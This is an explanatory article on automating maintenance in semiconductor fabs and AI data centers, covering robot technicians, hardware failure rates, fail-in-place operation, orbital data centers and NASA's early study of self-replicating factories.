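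Industry insiders cited in TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署* put automation at 90% in the front end, where a fab builds chips on silicon wafers, and 80% in the back end, which tests and packages them. Readers can infer little about staffing from these percentages without knowing what they measure. Xiaomi gives a similar rate, 81%, for phone lines that have about 220 workers each.

### Moving the wafers

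A modern wafer is a disk of silicon 300 millimeters across. It goes through hundreds of steps in which machines deposit thin films, print patterns on them and etch material away. It returns to the same kinds of machine many times. One speck of dust can ruin a chip, and people shed skin and fibers. Chip factories therefore had a reason to keep people away from the wafers even where wages were low.

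A typical move between two machines works like this:

1. The wafers sit in a sealed plastic carrier that holds up to 25 of them.
2. A vehicle on an overhead rail picks up the carrier and lowers it onto the loading port of a machine.
3. The machine opens the carrier against its own door, so the wafers never meet the air of the room. A small robot takes them inside one at a time.
4. After processing, the robot puts the wafers back, and another vehicle takes the carrier to the next machine or to a storage rack.

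Dispatching software routes each carrier based on which machines are qualified for the next step, how urgent the order is and how long the wafers have been waiting. Some wafers can't wait long. A freshly cleaned silicon surface starts to oxidize, for example, so the next step may have to begin within a few hours. If a furnace fails while six full carriers are waiting for it, and no other furnace is free in time, the fab may have to clean 150 wafers again or scrap them. Buffers help an unattended fab less than they help a machine shop, where a steel shaft can sit on its pallet all weekend.

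Changeover is easier in chip factories than in most others. Two chips made with the same process need different masks (the plates that carry the patterns) and may need different machine settings. But the wafers and carriers stay the same, so nobody has to fit new grippers as at Xiaomi or new clamps as at Zeekr.

### Correcting the process

Fabs also adjust many settings automatically between wafers or batches. Suppose a machine should deposit a film 100 nanometers thick, and the control software expects the film to grow by 2 nanometers a second. The machine runs for 50 seconds, but the film comes out at 98 nanometers, a rate of 1.96. Some of the difference may be measurement error, so the controller only moves part of the way toward the new value:

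new estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × old estimate.

With a weight w of 0.3, the estimate falls to 1.988 nanometers a second and the next run lasts 50.3 seconds. If the rate stays at 1.96, later runs settle at about 51 seconds. A larger weight corrects for a real change faster but also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors.

In the 1980s, Beretta's lathes corrected themselves in a similar way, using measurements of finished gun parts. In a fab, this kind of control removes much of an operator's work and can lengthen the time between services by keeping the process within its limits for longer. However, deposits still build up on the chamber walls. The controller compensates for their effect on the film, but it cannot stop them from flaking off onto a wafer.

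### How long a fab could run untouched

The chip industry keeps unusually careful records of what its machines are doing. SEMI's *Specification for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* (E10) divides a machine's time into six states that cannot overlap. Weidman used this standard for failures and assists.

| State | What the machine is doing |
|---|---|
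| Productive | Processing wafers |
| Standby | Ready to run, but without work or without someone to start it |
| Engineering | Able to run, but in use for experiments |
| Scheduled downtime | Stopped for preventive maintenance or other planned work |
| Unscheduled downtime | Failed, including time spent waiting for a technician or a part |
| Nonscheduled time | Outside the hours in which the fab planned to use it |

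INFICON, which supplies sensors and software to fabs, counts the first three states as "uptime" when it judges maintenance. For production managers, it leaves out engineering time because a machine running experiments isn't making anything to sell.

A fab can overstate its machines' uptime by recording downtime as engineering time. After a repair, an engineer may spend hours running test wafers. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends counting those hours as downtime if production could not have used the machine. Recording 24 hours of such tests on a machine each month as engineering time would raise its reported uptime by about three percentage points.

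Weidman's wafer coater lost about 7% of its time to planned maintenance, more than twice the 3% it lost to failures. Other machines have different ratios, and newer ones may do better.

The table shows what would happen if everybody left a fab where every machine, like the same coater, had 250 hours between failures. It assumes that each machine needs preventive maintenance once every 30 days, that the due dates are spread evenly over the month, and that every machine is working at the start. It leaves out minor stoppages.

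| Time without people | Not yet due for maintenance | Not yet failed | Still running within schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 98% | 95% | 94% |
| 24 hours | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| 7 days | 77% | 51% | 39% |
| 30 days | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A fab like this could run unattended for a night but not for the 720 hours that Fanuc claims for its robot cells. Output would also fall faster than the number of running machines, since every wafer has to pass through many kinds of equipment. The fab usually owns several machines of each kind, which gives it some protection because the software can send wafers to another machine when one stops. If all the machines of one kind stop, wafers pile up in front of them even if the rest are running.

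### Servicing an etch chamber

An etch chamber removes material from a wafer with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also attacks the chamber. It wears away the ring that surrounds the wafer and leaves a polymer film on the walls, so technicians have to open the chamber regularly. The details differ between machines, but the job usually runs as follows:

1. **Take the machine out of production.** A technician checks that no wafers remain inside and tells the dispatching software to send work elsewhere.
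2. **Purge and vent.** The machine flushes out toxic and corrosive gases with nitrogen, often several times, and hot parts cool down. Technicians lock off the gas and power supplies. Nitrogen then brings the chamber from a vacuum up to the pressure of the room.
3. **Open the chamber.** The technicians check for leftover gas and lift the lid, often with a hoist.
4. **Replace the worn parts.** They take out the ring, liners and other consumable parts and bag them for disposal or cleaning elsewhere. A worn part can stick, and a brittle one can crack.
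5. **Clean what stays.** They wipe or scrape off the residue without scratching the coating underneath, since a scratch can become a new source of particles.
6. **Reseal.** They fit new rubber seals, position the new parts and tighten the bolts evenly. A single hair across a seal can cause a leak.
7. **Pump down and check for leaks.** The pumps restore the vacuum. A technician then closes the valve to the pumps and watches how fast the pressure rises.
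8. **Requalify the machine.** It runs a series of test wafers before anyone sends it a product.

Some cleaning no longer needs this procedure. Many deposition chambers, which add films instead of removing them, run a cleaning plasma between wafers to strip deposits from their walls. Like Fanuc's automatic die cleaning, this automates a frequent, predictable job. Technicians still have to open the chamber when its parts wear out.

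### Why requalification takes judgment

The leak check already requires some interpretation. Air entering through a bad seal raises the pressure at a steady rate. Water evaporating from the newly cleaned walls also raises it, but more and more slowly as the walls dry, and for the first few minutes the two can look alike. If a technician mistakes water for a leak, the team reopens a good chamber and lets in more moisture, whereas mistaking a leak for water lets air into the process.

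A clean chamber behaves differently from a used one, so the machine usually processes a few spare wafers first to coat the walls and bring the parts to a steady temperature. Test wafers then show how many particles fall on the surface, how fast the chamber etches and whether it etches evenly.

Suppose the average etch rate is correct but the edge of the wafer etches 3% too fast. The new ring may sit slightly too high, the robot may be placing the wafer off center, or a loose bolt may be disrupting the flow of heat. An engineer can often hide the symptom by changing the settings and return the machine to production the same day, but if a bolt is loose, the error may grow. Reopening the chamber to check means repeating most of the job. The choice depends on what this machine did after its last service, what the team changed this time and how much error the product can tolerate.

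A chamber can pass a test and still have a fault, because test wafers are often blank, while product wafers carry fine patterns. Some faults appear only in a later measurement. If a chamber handles 15 wafers an hour and a fault takes a week to show, 2,520 wafers will have gone through the chamber by then.

Most of this evidence is numbers that a computer can read, so software may take over much of the judgment before a robot can free a stuck ring. The software would need good records of what the technicians did. If someone tightens a bolt in the wrong order, the records won't show it unless the tool or the technician logs it.

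### The people in the fab

Equipment technicians do most routine service, and process engineers decide when a machine is fit to return to production. Vendors' field service engineers help with harder repairs and upgrades. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, depend especially heavily on their maker's specialists.

At the coater's availability, a fab with 500 such machines would have 50 down at any moment. If two people worked on each, the fab would need 100 on duty around the clock, or a maintenance staff of about 420 working 40 hours a week. The true number could be lower, since a machine waiting for a part or running test wafers may not occupy anyone. But the estimate leaves out the process engineers and everyone who looks after the building, its pumps and its gas supplies.

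Fully automatic transport would hardly change those 420 jobs. Raising availability from 90% to 95% would halve them if downtime fell because maintenance was quicker or less frequent, not because there was less waiting.

### Lam's robot technician

In December 2024 Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart that services etch machines. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, describes how it works. Someone guides the cart to a machine and docks it there, and a technician or engineer then operates the arm remotely. The arm can reach 85 centimeters, lift five kilograms and change its own tools. Dextro had three tasks at its launch:

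- It installs consumable parts and presses them into place, with more than twice the accuracy of a person, according to Lam. The fit affects how evenly the chamber etches at the edge of the wafer.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum. Lam puts the error rate for people at up to 5%.
- It removes polymer from the side walls without anyone having to dismantle the lower chamber. People who do this by hand need heavy breathing protection.

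These tasks cover parts of steps 4, 5 and 6 of the job above. They don't include venting the chamber, finding a leak or deciding whether to release the machine. A five-kilogram limit also rules out many chamber lids and pumps.

The 5% error rate for bolts could apply to each bolt or to the whole job. If it applies to each bolt and a seal has 12, a person would tighten all of them correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 99% at an error rate of 0.1%. If it applies to the whole job, people already get it right 19 times out of 20, and the gain is much smaller. Semiconductor Digest, which carries Lam's announcement, gives the same figure but doesn't specify which one it means.

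The announcement also promises "sub-micron precision", which is unlikely to come from the arm itself. Dextro uses a UR5e, a standard industrial model that its maker rates as repeatable to about 30 micrometers. Any finer precision would have to come from Lam's attachments or from surfaces on the machine that guide the part into position.

Russel Dover, a general manager at Lam, told Oitzman that Dextro takes up to 30 minutes per task, including docking, and that the same task takes two to four times as long by hand. One Dextro can service up to 100 chambers that each need maintenance once a month. At 30 minutes each, that takes 50 hours a month instead of 100 to 200, saving 50 to 150 hours, or roughly a third to nearly all of one technician's job. If every chamber needed all three tasks, the saving could be three times as large. But the robot's operator is busy while it works, so it makes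 technicians faster without fully replacing them.

For the fab, the extra running time may be worth more than the labor saved. Shortening a monthly service by an hour gives 100 chambers 100 more hours of production each month. Avoiding a bad seal also prevents a second service. Dover's figures come from the company selling the robot, but Young Ju Kim, who heads etch technology for Samsung's memory chips, also credited Dextro with "error-free maintenance".

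At launch, Dextro worked only on two series of Lam's own Flex etchers. Lam said then that several advanced fabs were already using it and that it would support more machines from 2025. Lam Research's *Velocity* page, updated in September 2026, still lists Dextro among the products in its menu.

### Samsung's plan for 2030

Samsung has the best-known plan to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* relays a Korean report that the company wanted entirely unmanned fabs by that year. The evidence at the time was a sensor system that monitored production and could automatically keep the plasma even across a wafer. The article puts Samsung's spending on such projects at tens of millions of won, which is only tens of thousands of dollars and probably a mistake. Keeping the plasma even reduces the need for adjustments, but it doesn't replace worn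 parts.

Samsung's own wording is weaker. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) reports that the company announced in March that it would turn its plants at home and abroad into "AI autonomous factories" and introduce humanoid robots in phases. The article defines such a factory as one that actively uses AI in all its manufacturing processes, a definition that a plant with hundreds of technicians could meet.

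Much of the preparation so far concerns data. In 2025, NVIDIA described a digital twin of a Samsung fab for planning operations, detecting anomalies and improving the flow of materials. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (June 2026), citing the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, reported that Samsung had built a platform to share live process data with its equipment and parts suppliers. Samsung and the suppliers would analyze the data together and eventually use it in an AI system that runs the fab. The platform extends the arrangement Fanuc and GM began with robots and could likewise move more of the diagnosis to the vendors.

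Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* presents the plan as a response to a dispute over bonuses. That is Saleem's interpretation, and the 2030 target predates the dispute. Sharing data would also do little to help Samsung through a long strike. In the example above, only 39% of the machines are still running within schedule after a week without maintenance, however well the software works.

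*Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that Samsung had formed a group to put robots in its fabs and would probably use them first for preventive maintenance. ETNews reported in November that the group, called the Robotics Team and led by a vice president, would choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using robots in production in 2028.

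On that schedule, Samsung would have two to three years to get from its first maintenance robots to fabs without people. It would have to develop and test a procedure for every kind of machine while the fabs were running. It seems possible that robots will do a sizable share of the routine work by 2030, but a fully unstaffed fab by then would require almost every trial to succeed the first time.

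### Robots below the clean room

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has more experience with mobile robots, though mostly for inspection. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) reports that the company has used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, for more than four years at its plant in Burlington, Vermont. In Singapore, two Spots had made over 90,000 inspections since April, with a 99% success rate. They work in the sub-fab, the level under the clean room that holds pumps and other supporting equipment.

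Together, the two robots made nearly 400 inspections a day and failed at about four. A person can easily repeat four inspections, and a missed reading on a pump seldom matters if the robot returns the next day. A failed attempt to seat a part in an etch chamber is more serious, because it can scratch the chamber or keep the machine out of production. Spot's record is good evidence that robots can inspect equipment but little evidence that they can repair it. GlobalFoundries' chief manufacturing officer, Pradip Singh, credits the robots with helping the company find problems before they cause downtime.

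The company also plans to put Spot into its fabs in Dresden and Malta, New York. In early 2027 it will begin testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, as the first customer outside the car industry in the Atlas early adopter program. The aim is to find suitable tasks, work out what integration would require and begin training, so nobody has yet assigned Atlas a particular maintenance job.

### Where a fab resembles Fanuc

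Fanuc's cells run for a long time because the company keeps making similar products, builds many of its own machines and can design parts to suit its robots. Wafers suit robots at least as well as Fanuc's parts do, because every wafer in a fab has the same diameter and arrives in the same kind of carrier, while Fanuc's robots have to find and grip castings of many shapes. Fabs also spread the cost of automation over a great many chips.

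A typical fab has hundreds of machines, according to Lam's announcement, and each needs regular, complex maintenance. They come from many vendors, so the chipmaker can't simply redesign a chamber lid to suit a robot, the way Fanuc redesigned the arm whose cables kept breaking. If a fab had 50 chamber designs and each service involved ten manual tasks, robots would need 500 procedures to do all the work. Dextro began with three, on two related series of machines.

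The process also keeps changing. Engineers alter settings and materials to increase the share of working chips, and each new generation brings new equipment. Fanuc spent 22 years removing the causes of stoppages from one cabinet factory, but a leading fab may replace a machine or change its use long before anyone has learned that much about its failures.

Toolmakers are better placed than chipmakers to automate maintenance. Lam sells the same etcher to fabs around the world, so it can develop a maintenance procedure once and use it on every machine. It can also design the next model with lighter parts, fewer bolts and fixed points that a robot can locate. Hamtramck's snap-in fasteners similarly helped both people and robots. A fab full of older machines would benefit from these design changes only slowly, as it replaced them.

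Shared standards could speed up the automation of maintenance. One system of overhead vehicles can serve machines from different makers across a fab because those makers agreed on common carriers and loading ports. However, the machines' chambers still differ in their lids, bolts and internal parts. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reports that the three memory makers are working on common charging standards for mobile robots in fabs, as groundwork for unmanned manufacturing. A common charger would let robots from different makers share a clean room's scarce floor space. To service the machines, those robots would also need standard ways to dock, open a chamber and exchange a worn part.

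## Data centers: replacing broken parts or leaving them in place

Many of the chips that fabs make go into data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A data center needs nobody on the floor while everything works, because software assigns the jobs and there is no material to load. People come in to install and repair equipment. An owner who wants to avoid sending people in for repairs can use robots, or can leave broken units where they are and run on spare capacity, which engineers call fail-in-place.

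### What technicians do

Accelerators are the processors that do most of the calculation in AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe how Google repairs the machines that hold them. A machine built around Nvidia's H100, for example, may have eight GPUs on a tray, along with ordinary processors, memory, network switches, a motherboard and many cables. Each machine has over 100 parts that a technician can replace on site, and when one fails, the whole machine stops working. A repair goes like this:

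1. Monitoring software notices abnormal readings and takes the machine out of service.
2. A series of stress tests, lasting many hours, shows whether the machine is healthy.
3. If it is not, diagnosis software picks out the parts most likely to be faulty and prescribes an action, taking into account what technicians have already tried.
4. A technician carries out the action.
5. The machine goes through the tests again. If it still fails after a set number of rounds, expert technicians diagnose it themselves.

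Google had run the diagnosis software HardwareDx for six months in more than 50 clusters, and it cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on TPU machines compared with hand-written rules. Like Fanuc's remote service, it helps people identify sooner which part to work on, but it does not replace the part.

Network links need especially frequent attention. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's technicians deal with a bad link. They usually begin with the transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light. They pull it out, wait a few seconds and push it back in, which is surprisingly effective. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical fiber, since a speck of dirt can cause errors that come and go with temperature or vibration. A fast link may have eight fibers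 in one connector, and the technician has to inspect each of them. After that they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch. Most physical repairs take days, although technicians complete some urgent ones within hours.

Technicians also swap failed drives, fix leaks in liquid-cooled machines and install new racks.

### How often AI hardware fails

Companies training large models often report how long a job runs before something interrupts it. The table converts three such figures into the average time one accelerator would run per interruption. The first two come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) and the third from Wen and colleagues.

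| System | Accelerators | Time between interruptions | Accelerator-years per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training of the language model OPT-175B | 992 | About 14 hours | 1.6 |
| A 3,000-GPU cluster, at its best | 3,000 | 56.6 hours | 19 |
| Clusters of 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 15 to 18 minutes | 2.9 to 3.4 |

These figures don't show how many parts broke, because a training job can also stop after a software crash, a memory error that a restart clears or a network link that drops out for a few seconds. When a job spans a whole cluster, one failed machine can leave thousands of others idle, as on a strict production line. Engineers save the state of the job at intervals so that software can restart it on other machines from the last saved point. Failures can still waste a lot of time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an analysis showing that Meta spent 56% of the OPT-175B training time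 dealing with them.

Estimates of how often network links fail also vary widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation in which each link between a server and a switch fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then have its first failure in less than half an hour. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that the Chinese company Alibaba found that only 0.057% of such links failed per month, or one failure per link every 146 years. At that rate, 100,000 links would have a failure about every 13 hours.

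The best figure for hardware failures comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM's AI clusters had failure rates of 2–5% per month and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If the percentages refer to servers with eight accelerators each, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 8 to 21 server failures a day. With an interruption every 15 to 18 minutes, the same cluster would have 80 to 96 interruptions a day, so between a tenth and a quarter of them would involve hardware that needs repair. This estimate combines figures from different companies, and the true share could easily be outside that range.

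Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that an H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system. Delta's GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, and the least reliable component was a small processor that helps manage the GPU. Many such errors do not require a new part, but a GPU that keeps producing them is of little use for a long training job.

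### What happens without repairs

If 5% of accelerators failed permanently each year, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 14 replacements a day. If a server stops when any of its eight accelerators fails, the cluster loses capacity much faster than it would from the dead accelerators alone.

| Time without repairs | Accelerators still working | Servers with all eight working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 66% |
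| 2 years | 90% | 44% |
| 3 years | 86% | 29% |
| 5 years | 77% | 13% |

After five years, 64% of accelerators would still work but be in servers that had stopped. The 5% rate is only an example, but losing 34% of servers in a year equals a loss of 3.4% a month, which is within IBM's range.

A data center with technicians loses very little capacity to failures. If each failure took a server out of service for three days, about 41 servers would be down at once, or 0.3% of the cluster. At two hours per replacement, 14 replacements a day would keep only about five full-time technicians busy. Repairs to cables, drives and cooling equipment would add to that, but the wages would still be small beside the cost of 100,000 accelerators. An owner on land therefore has little reason to leave broken servers in place just to save on wages.

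Fail-in-place works better if the software can do without a few accelerators. Suppose they come in groups of 72, and a group needs only 64 to do its job. With no spares, a group would have a 2.5% chance of lasting a year with every accelerator working. With eight spares, which make up 11% of the hardware, it would have a 99% chance of still having 64 working accelerators after a year, but only a 1% chance after five years.

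Data centers with technicians need spare accelerators too. Cui estimates that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to handle GPU failures, or a quarter of that if each GPU were available 99.9% of the time. Hong and colleagues note that providing a spare for every network link or memory module in an AI cluster would be impractical because of the cost and power use.

The software also has to detect components that are failing slowly. *MCCL* describes hardware that keeps working at reduced speed, and in a synchronized job the other machines have to wait for it. In one study, slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and those caused by faulty hardware can last much longer. If nobody will replace a slow part, the software has to remove it from the job.

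### Microsoft's underwater data center

Project Natick is the best-known test of fail-in-place. In spring 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel container 117 feet (36 meters) deep off Scotland's Orkney Islands. It held 12 racks and 864 servers, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Nobody could reach them until Microsoft retrieved the container on July 9, 2020, so any server that failed stayed where it was.

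Microsoft reported that servers in its underwater data center failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. Published failure counts differ slightly. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight failures among the 864 servers. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* gives six failures among 855 servers at sea and eight among 135 on land, or 0.7% against 5.9%. The comment's figures fit Microsoft's claim better, because eight failures at sea would be about one-sixth of the rate on land.

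On the lower count, there were only 14 failures. If servers were equally likely to fail in either place, the chance of eight or more of the 14 occurring in the smaller group on land would be about 1 in 6,000. The servers at sea were therefore almost certainly more reliable, but with so few failures, the true difference in failure rates could plausibly be anywhere from threefold to more than twentyfold.

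According to Microsoft, the team suspected two main causes. The container was full of nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was there to bump the components. Work by Hong and colleagues makes the second explanation more plausible. They report that when technicians move optical cables to reach a part, those cables can lose data, and that vibration can cause further faults nearby, some permanent. But Natick changed the air and removed the people at the same time, so we can't tell from the failure counts how much each contributed. A company could also fill a hall on land with nitrogen, but technicians would then need breathing equipment to enter it.

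Ben Cutler, the project manager, said in an update quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft* that he had an economic model of how many servers he could afford to lose over time. The trial succeeded by that standard, since it lost under 1% of its servers in two years and those losses cost little. Microsoft still shelved the project, evidently for reasons other than reliability. An operator who wants newer servers has to raise the whole container, and AI companies replace their hardware often.

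Natick's result also applies only loosely to AI clusters. Even the control group on land lost about 3% of its servers a year, whereas IBM's monthly rates would mean 21–46% a year. IBM probably counted some faults that technicians could fix without replacing anything, but a machine with eight accelerators also has far more parts that can stop it.

### Data centers in orbit

Google is now testing computers in orbit, where technicians cannot easily reach them. Its Project Suncatcher aims to run AI calculations on solar-powered satellites. The first prototype reached orbit on October 1, 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes it as the size of a fridge. It carries four TPUs, to test how launch, radiation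 and extreme temperatures affect them, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that the experiments will last a year. That should be long enough to expose a serious weakness, but four chips can reveal little about long-term failure rates. If each chip had a 20% chance of failing within the year, all four would still survive 41% of the time. Kitson (2026) writes in *Google readies for first of three launches to form orbital data centre* that the satellite's launch is the first of three and that the eventual goal is a constellation that works together as a data center.

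*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examines what it would take to maintain an orbital data center, though satellite operators can also treat each satellite as disposable. In its example, robots service a data center that delivers one megawatt of power to its computers. The data center has ten working units of 100 kilowatts each, one in reserve, and about 200 replaceable cartridges of computing hardware.

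| Work per year for one megawatt | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Replacing parts that have failed or worn out | 70 operations |
| Planned replacement with newer hardware | 323 to 349 operations |
| Robot working time | 560 to 700 hours |
| Supplies launched from Earth | 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes |

These results come from a model, since nobody has operated such a facility. Failed and worn-out parts account for less than a fifth of the servicing work. A company that left them in place would still have to replace the rest of the hardware as it became outdated, or launch a new data center.

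The robots would also have to be extremely reliable. Turyshev wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need outside help after the robots have tried again, changed tools or called in another robot, and aims for one in 10,000 at large scale. At 400 operations per megawatt each year, a 500-megawatt facility would need 200,000 operations a year. At most 200 of those would need outside help under the first limit, and 20 under the second.

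Human visits become easier to justify as such a facility grows. In Turyshev's cost cases, occasional emergency visits begin to make sense at tens of megawatts. A permanent crew makes sense only at several hundred megawatts or more, because life support, radiation protection and an emergency return vehicle cost a lot even if there is little to repair. People would handle failures that nobody had modeled and adapt tools to damaged parts. The first version would have no crew, but Turyshev recommends designing it so that people could visit later.

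### Teaching robots to handle cables

On land, robots have to work in racks designed for human hands. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft Research adapt the levels used for self-driving cars to describe progress toward automated repair. At Level 2, a robot does particular tasks under supervision or remote control. At Level 3, it completes whole tasks with limited supervision. At Level 4, robots do every repair, so the halls no longer need to suit people. In 2024, Microsoft was working between Levels 2 and 3 and considered a fully self-maintaining data center "many years away".

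Microsoft chose to build small robots that share parts, because they cost less than one large robot and are easier to repair. One of them cleans transceivers. It detaches the cable, identifies the connector, inspects the fibers, cleans whatever is dirty and puts everything back together. It checks eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole job takes a few minutes. If the fiber still looks dirty, the robot sends a request for human help.

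Reaching the transceiver can be harder than cleaning it. A single switch may hold 96 transceivers, and their cables overlap and hide one another. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues describe a robot that uses cameras to build a 3D model of the cables and the transceiver's pull tab. The robot then plans a path that pushes cables gently aside. Its gripper has to get within a millimeter of the right position with only the target cable in its grasp, because it could damage a neighboring cable by closing on it. The method is for moderate clutter, with a single row of cables and some free space between them.

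Microsoft has since made progress with denser cables. On *CRAFT*, the web page of its robotics group, it describes one robot arm that parts the cables with a tool inspired by chopsticks while another inserts a transceiver. Both arms are UR5e models, like the one on Lam's Dextro. Another robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 accelerators, but Microsoft reports only that the success rate was high.

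For an independent test at the chipmaker Analog Devices, described in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) built a board that imitates the front of a crowded network switch. The robot had to unplug a fiber cable, press its end against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. People first demonstrated each stage about 100 times by controlling the robot remotely.

The best version grasped and inserted the cable in 76% of trials, compared with 36% for a simpler, one-camera version. With 48 trials per version, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The board was also at its easiest setting, with every other port empty, because the robot's two-finger gripper could not work cleanly among neighboring cables.

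With a 76% success rate, a robot that did 14 such jobs a day would fail at three or four, so a technician would have to stay nearby. If each attempt had an independent 76% chance of success, allowing up to five attempts per job would bring the failure rate below the one in 1,000 that Turyshev wants for orbit. But trying again does not remove the cause of a miss, as with Fanuc's automatic retries, and a badly aimed plug can damage the port.

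### Robots at work in data centers

Meta has gone furthest in publicly reported trials at working data centers. Most of the robots already in service do simple jobs. A self-driving tug moves heavy server racks, and a wheeled robot tracks inventory at several sites, including ones in Iowa and Virginia, according to the technology site tbreak. Meta is also testing whether the inventory robot can find failed equipment, but its camera can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still do some checks.

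Other trials involve actual repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, which draws on an investigation by Wired, describes three tasks:

- A cable-swapping robot disconnects and replaces network cables.
- A robot arm made by Kinova turns servers off and on again.
- Machines made by ABB reseat components at a site in Ohio.

The robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Their slowness matters less than it would on a car line with a 76-second cycle. If a server would otherwise wait two days for a technician, a robot that starts at once can take an hour over a ten-minute job and still return the server to service much sooner. However, the robots must avoid disturbing the cables next to the one they are fixing.

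A Meta worker told Wired that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually eliminate up to 80% of the work in some roles. That is one person's estimate, for jobs that are mostly cable handling. The remaining work could require someone at the site and would probably include the hardest faults to diagnose. That last person could be expensive to replace, as at IBM's printer factories.

Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* that four-legged robots also guard some of the largest data centers in the United States.

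### How long an AI installation could run alone

An AI data center could run without technicians for far longer than a chip factory, because computers do not jam and have no chamber linings to replace. Without technicians, most machines in a chip factory could be down or overdue for maintenance within a week.

The time until a tenth of the capacity is gone depends mostly on how much stops when one part fails.

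| Assumption | Time until 10% of capacity is lost |
|---|---|
| IBM's rate of 5% of servers a month | 2 months |
| 5% of accelerators a year, and a server stops when one of its eight fails | 3 months |
| IBM's rate of 2% of servers a month | 5 months |
| 5% of accelerators a year, and the other seven keep working | 2 years |
| Servers like Natick's control group on land | 3 to 4 years |

An ordinary AI cluster could therefore probably run for a few months before the losses became serious, and one designed for fail-in-place might last a few years. At the failure rate of Natick's servers, losing a tenth of them would take about 30 years, long after they had become obsolete.

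These estimates cover only the gradual loss of servers and accelerators. A leak or a failed switch can shut down a whole rack at once. Alibaba found that 0.051% of its rack switches crashed or had critical errors each month, so a data center with 1,000 of them would have a serious switch fault about every two months. Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so one can fail without cutting the server off. An unstaffed data center would need the same protection for its coolant pumps and anything else that many servers share.

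The effect of leaving broken parts in place also depends on what the servers do. A company can divide servers that answer users' requests into small independent groups, so it loses capacity a little at a time. A training job that needs a fixed number of accelerators can run at full speed only until the spares run out. The software then has to spread the job over fewer machines, if it can, or stop. In both cases, a person or robot will still have to install the next generation of hardware.

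## Could a factory build and repair itself? The NASA study and later arguments

A data center whose robots swapped its servers would still depend on chip factories, which depend on other factories for their machines. A production system that made all of these things for itself would have full closure. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of NASA's 1980 summer study, divides closure into matter, energy and information. The system must make all its own parts from the materials around it, generate enough power and control every step.

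The NASA team treated human supervision as information from outside. For factories on Earth, it helps to count labor as a fourth part, because a plant can have every program it requires and still need someone to free a jammed component by hand. Freitas and Merkle describe a system that might lack only labor. A company called Science Network designed a $3.2 million assembly plant that could build more than 700 kinds of small factory in shipping containers. Freitas and Merkle think it plausible that those small factories could together make a second assembly plant, but people would have to operate everything.

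*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that a self-replicating factory has to make all its components and all the tools for making those components. This makes closure demanding, because the tools have parts of their own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for making each kind add an average of 0.5 new kinds to the list. The list grows by 500, then 250, and eventually levels off at 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the list levels off at 10,000. If it is one or more, the list grows forever and the factory cannot copy itself.

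### A factory for the Moon

According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA study's leaders had informally decided to leave out fully self-replicating systems, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted on including them. Four participants then formed their own team. The whole study took ten weeks and cost less than $1 million.

The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Over a year it would unpack itself into a disk 120 meters across, and after that it would make 100 tons of its own components every working year:

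1. Paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs for the factory to stand on.
2. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory.
3. A chemical plant separates the soil into metals and other useful substances.
4. Casting machines and lasers turn these into parts.
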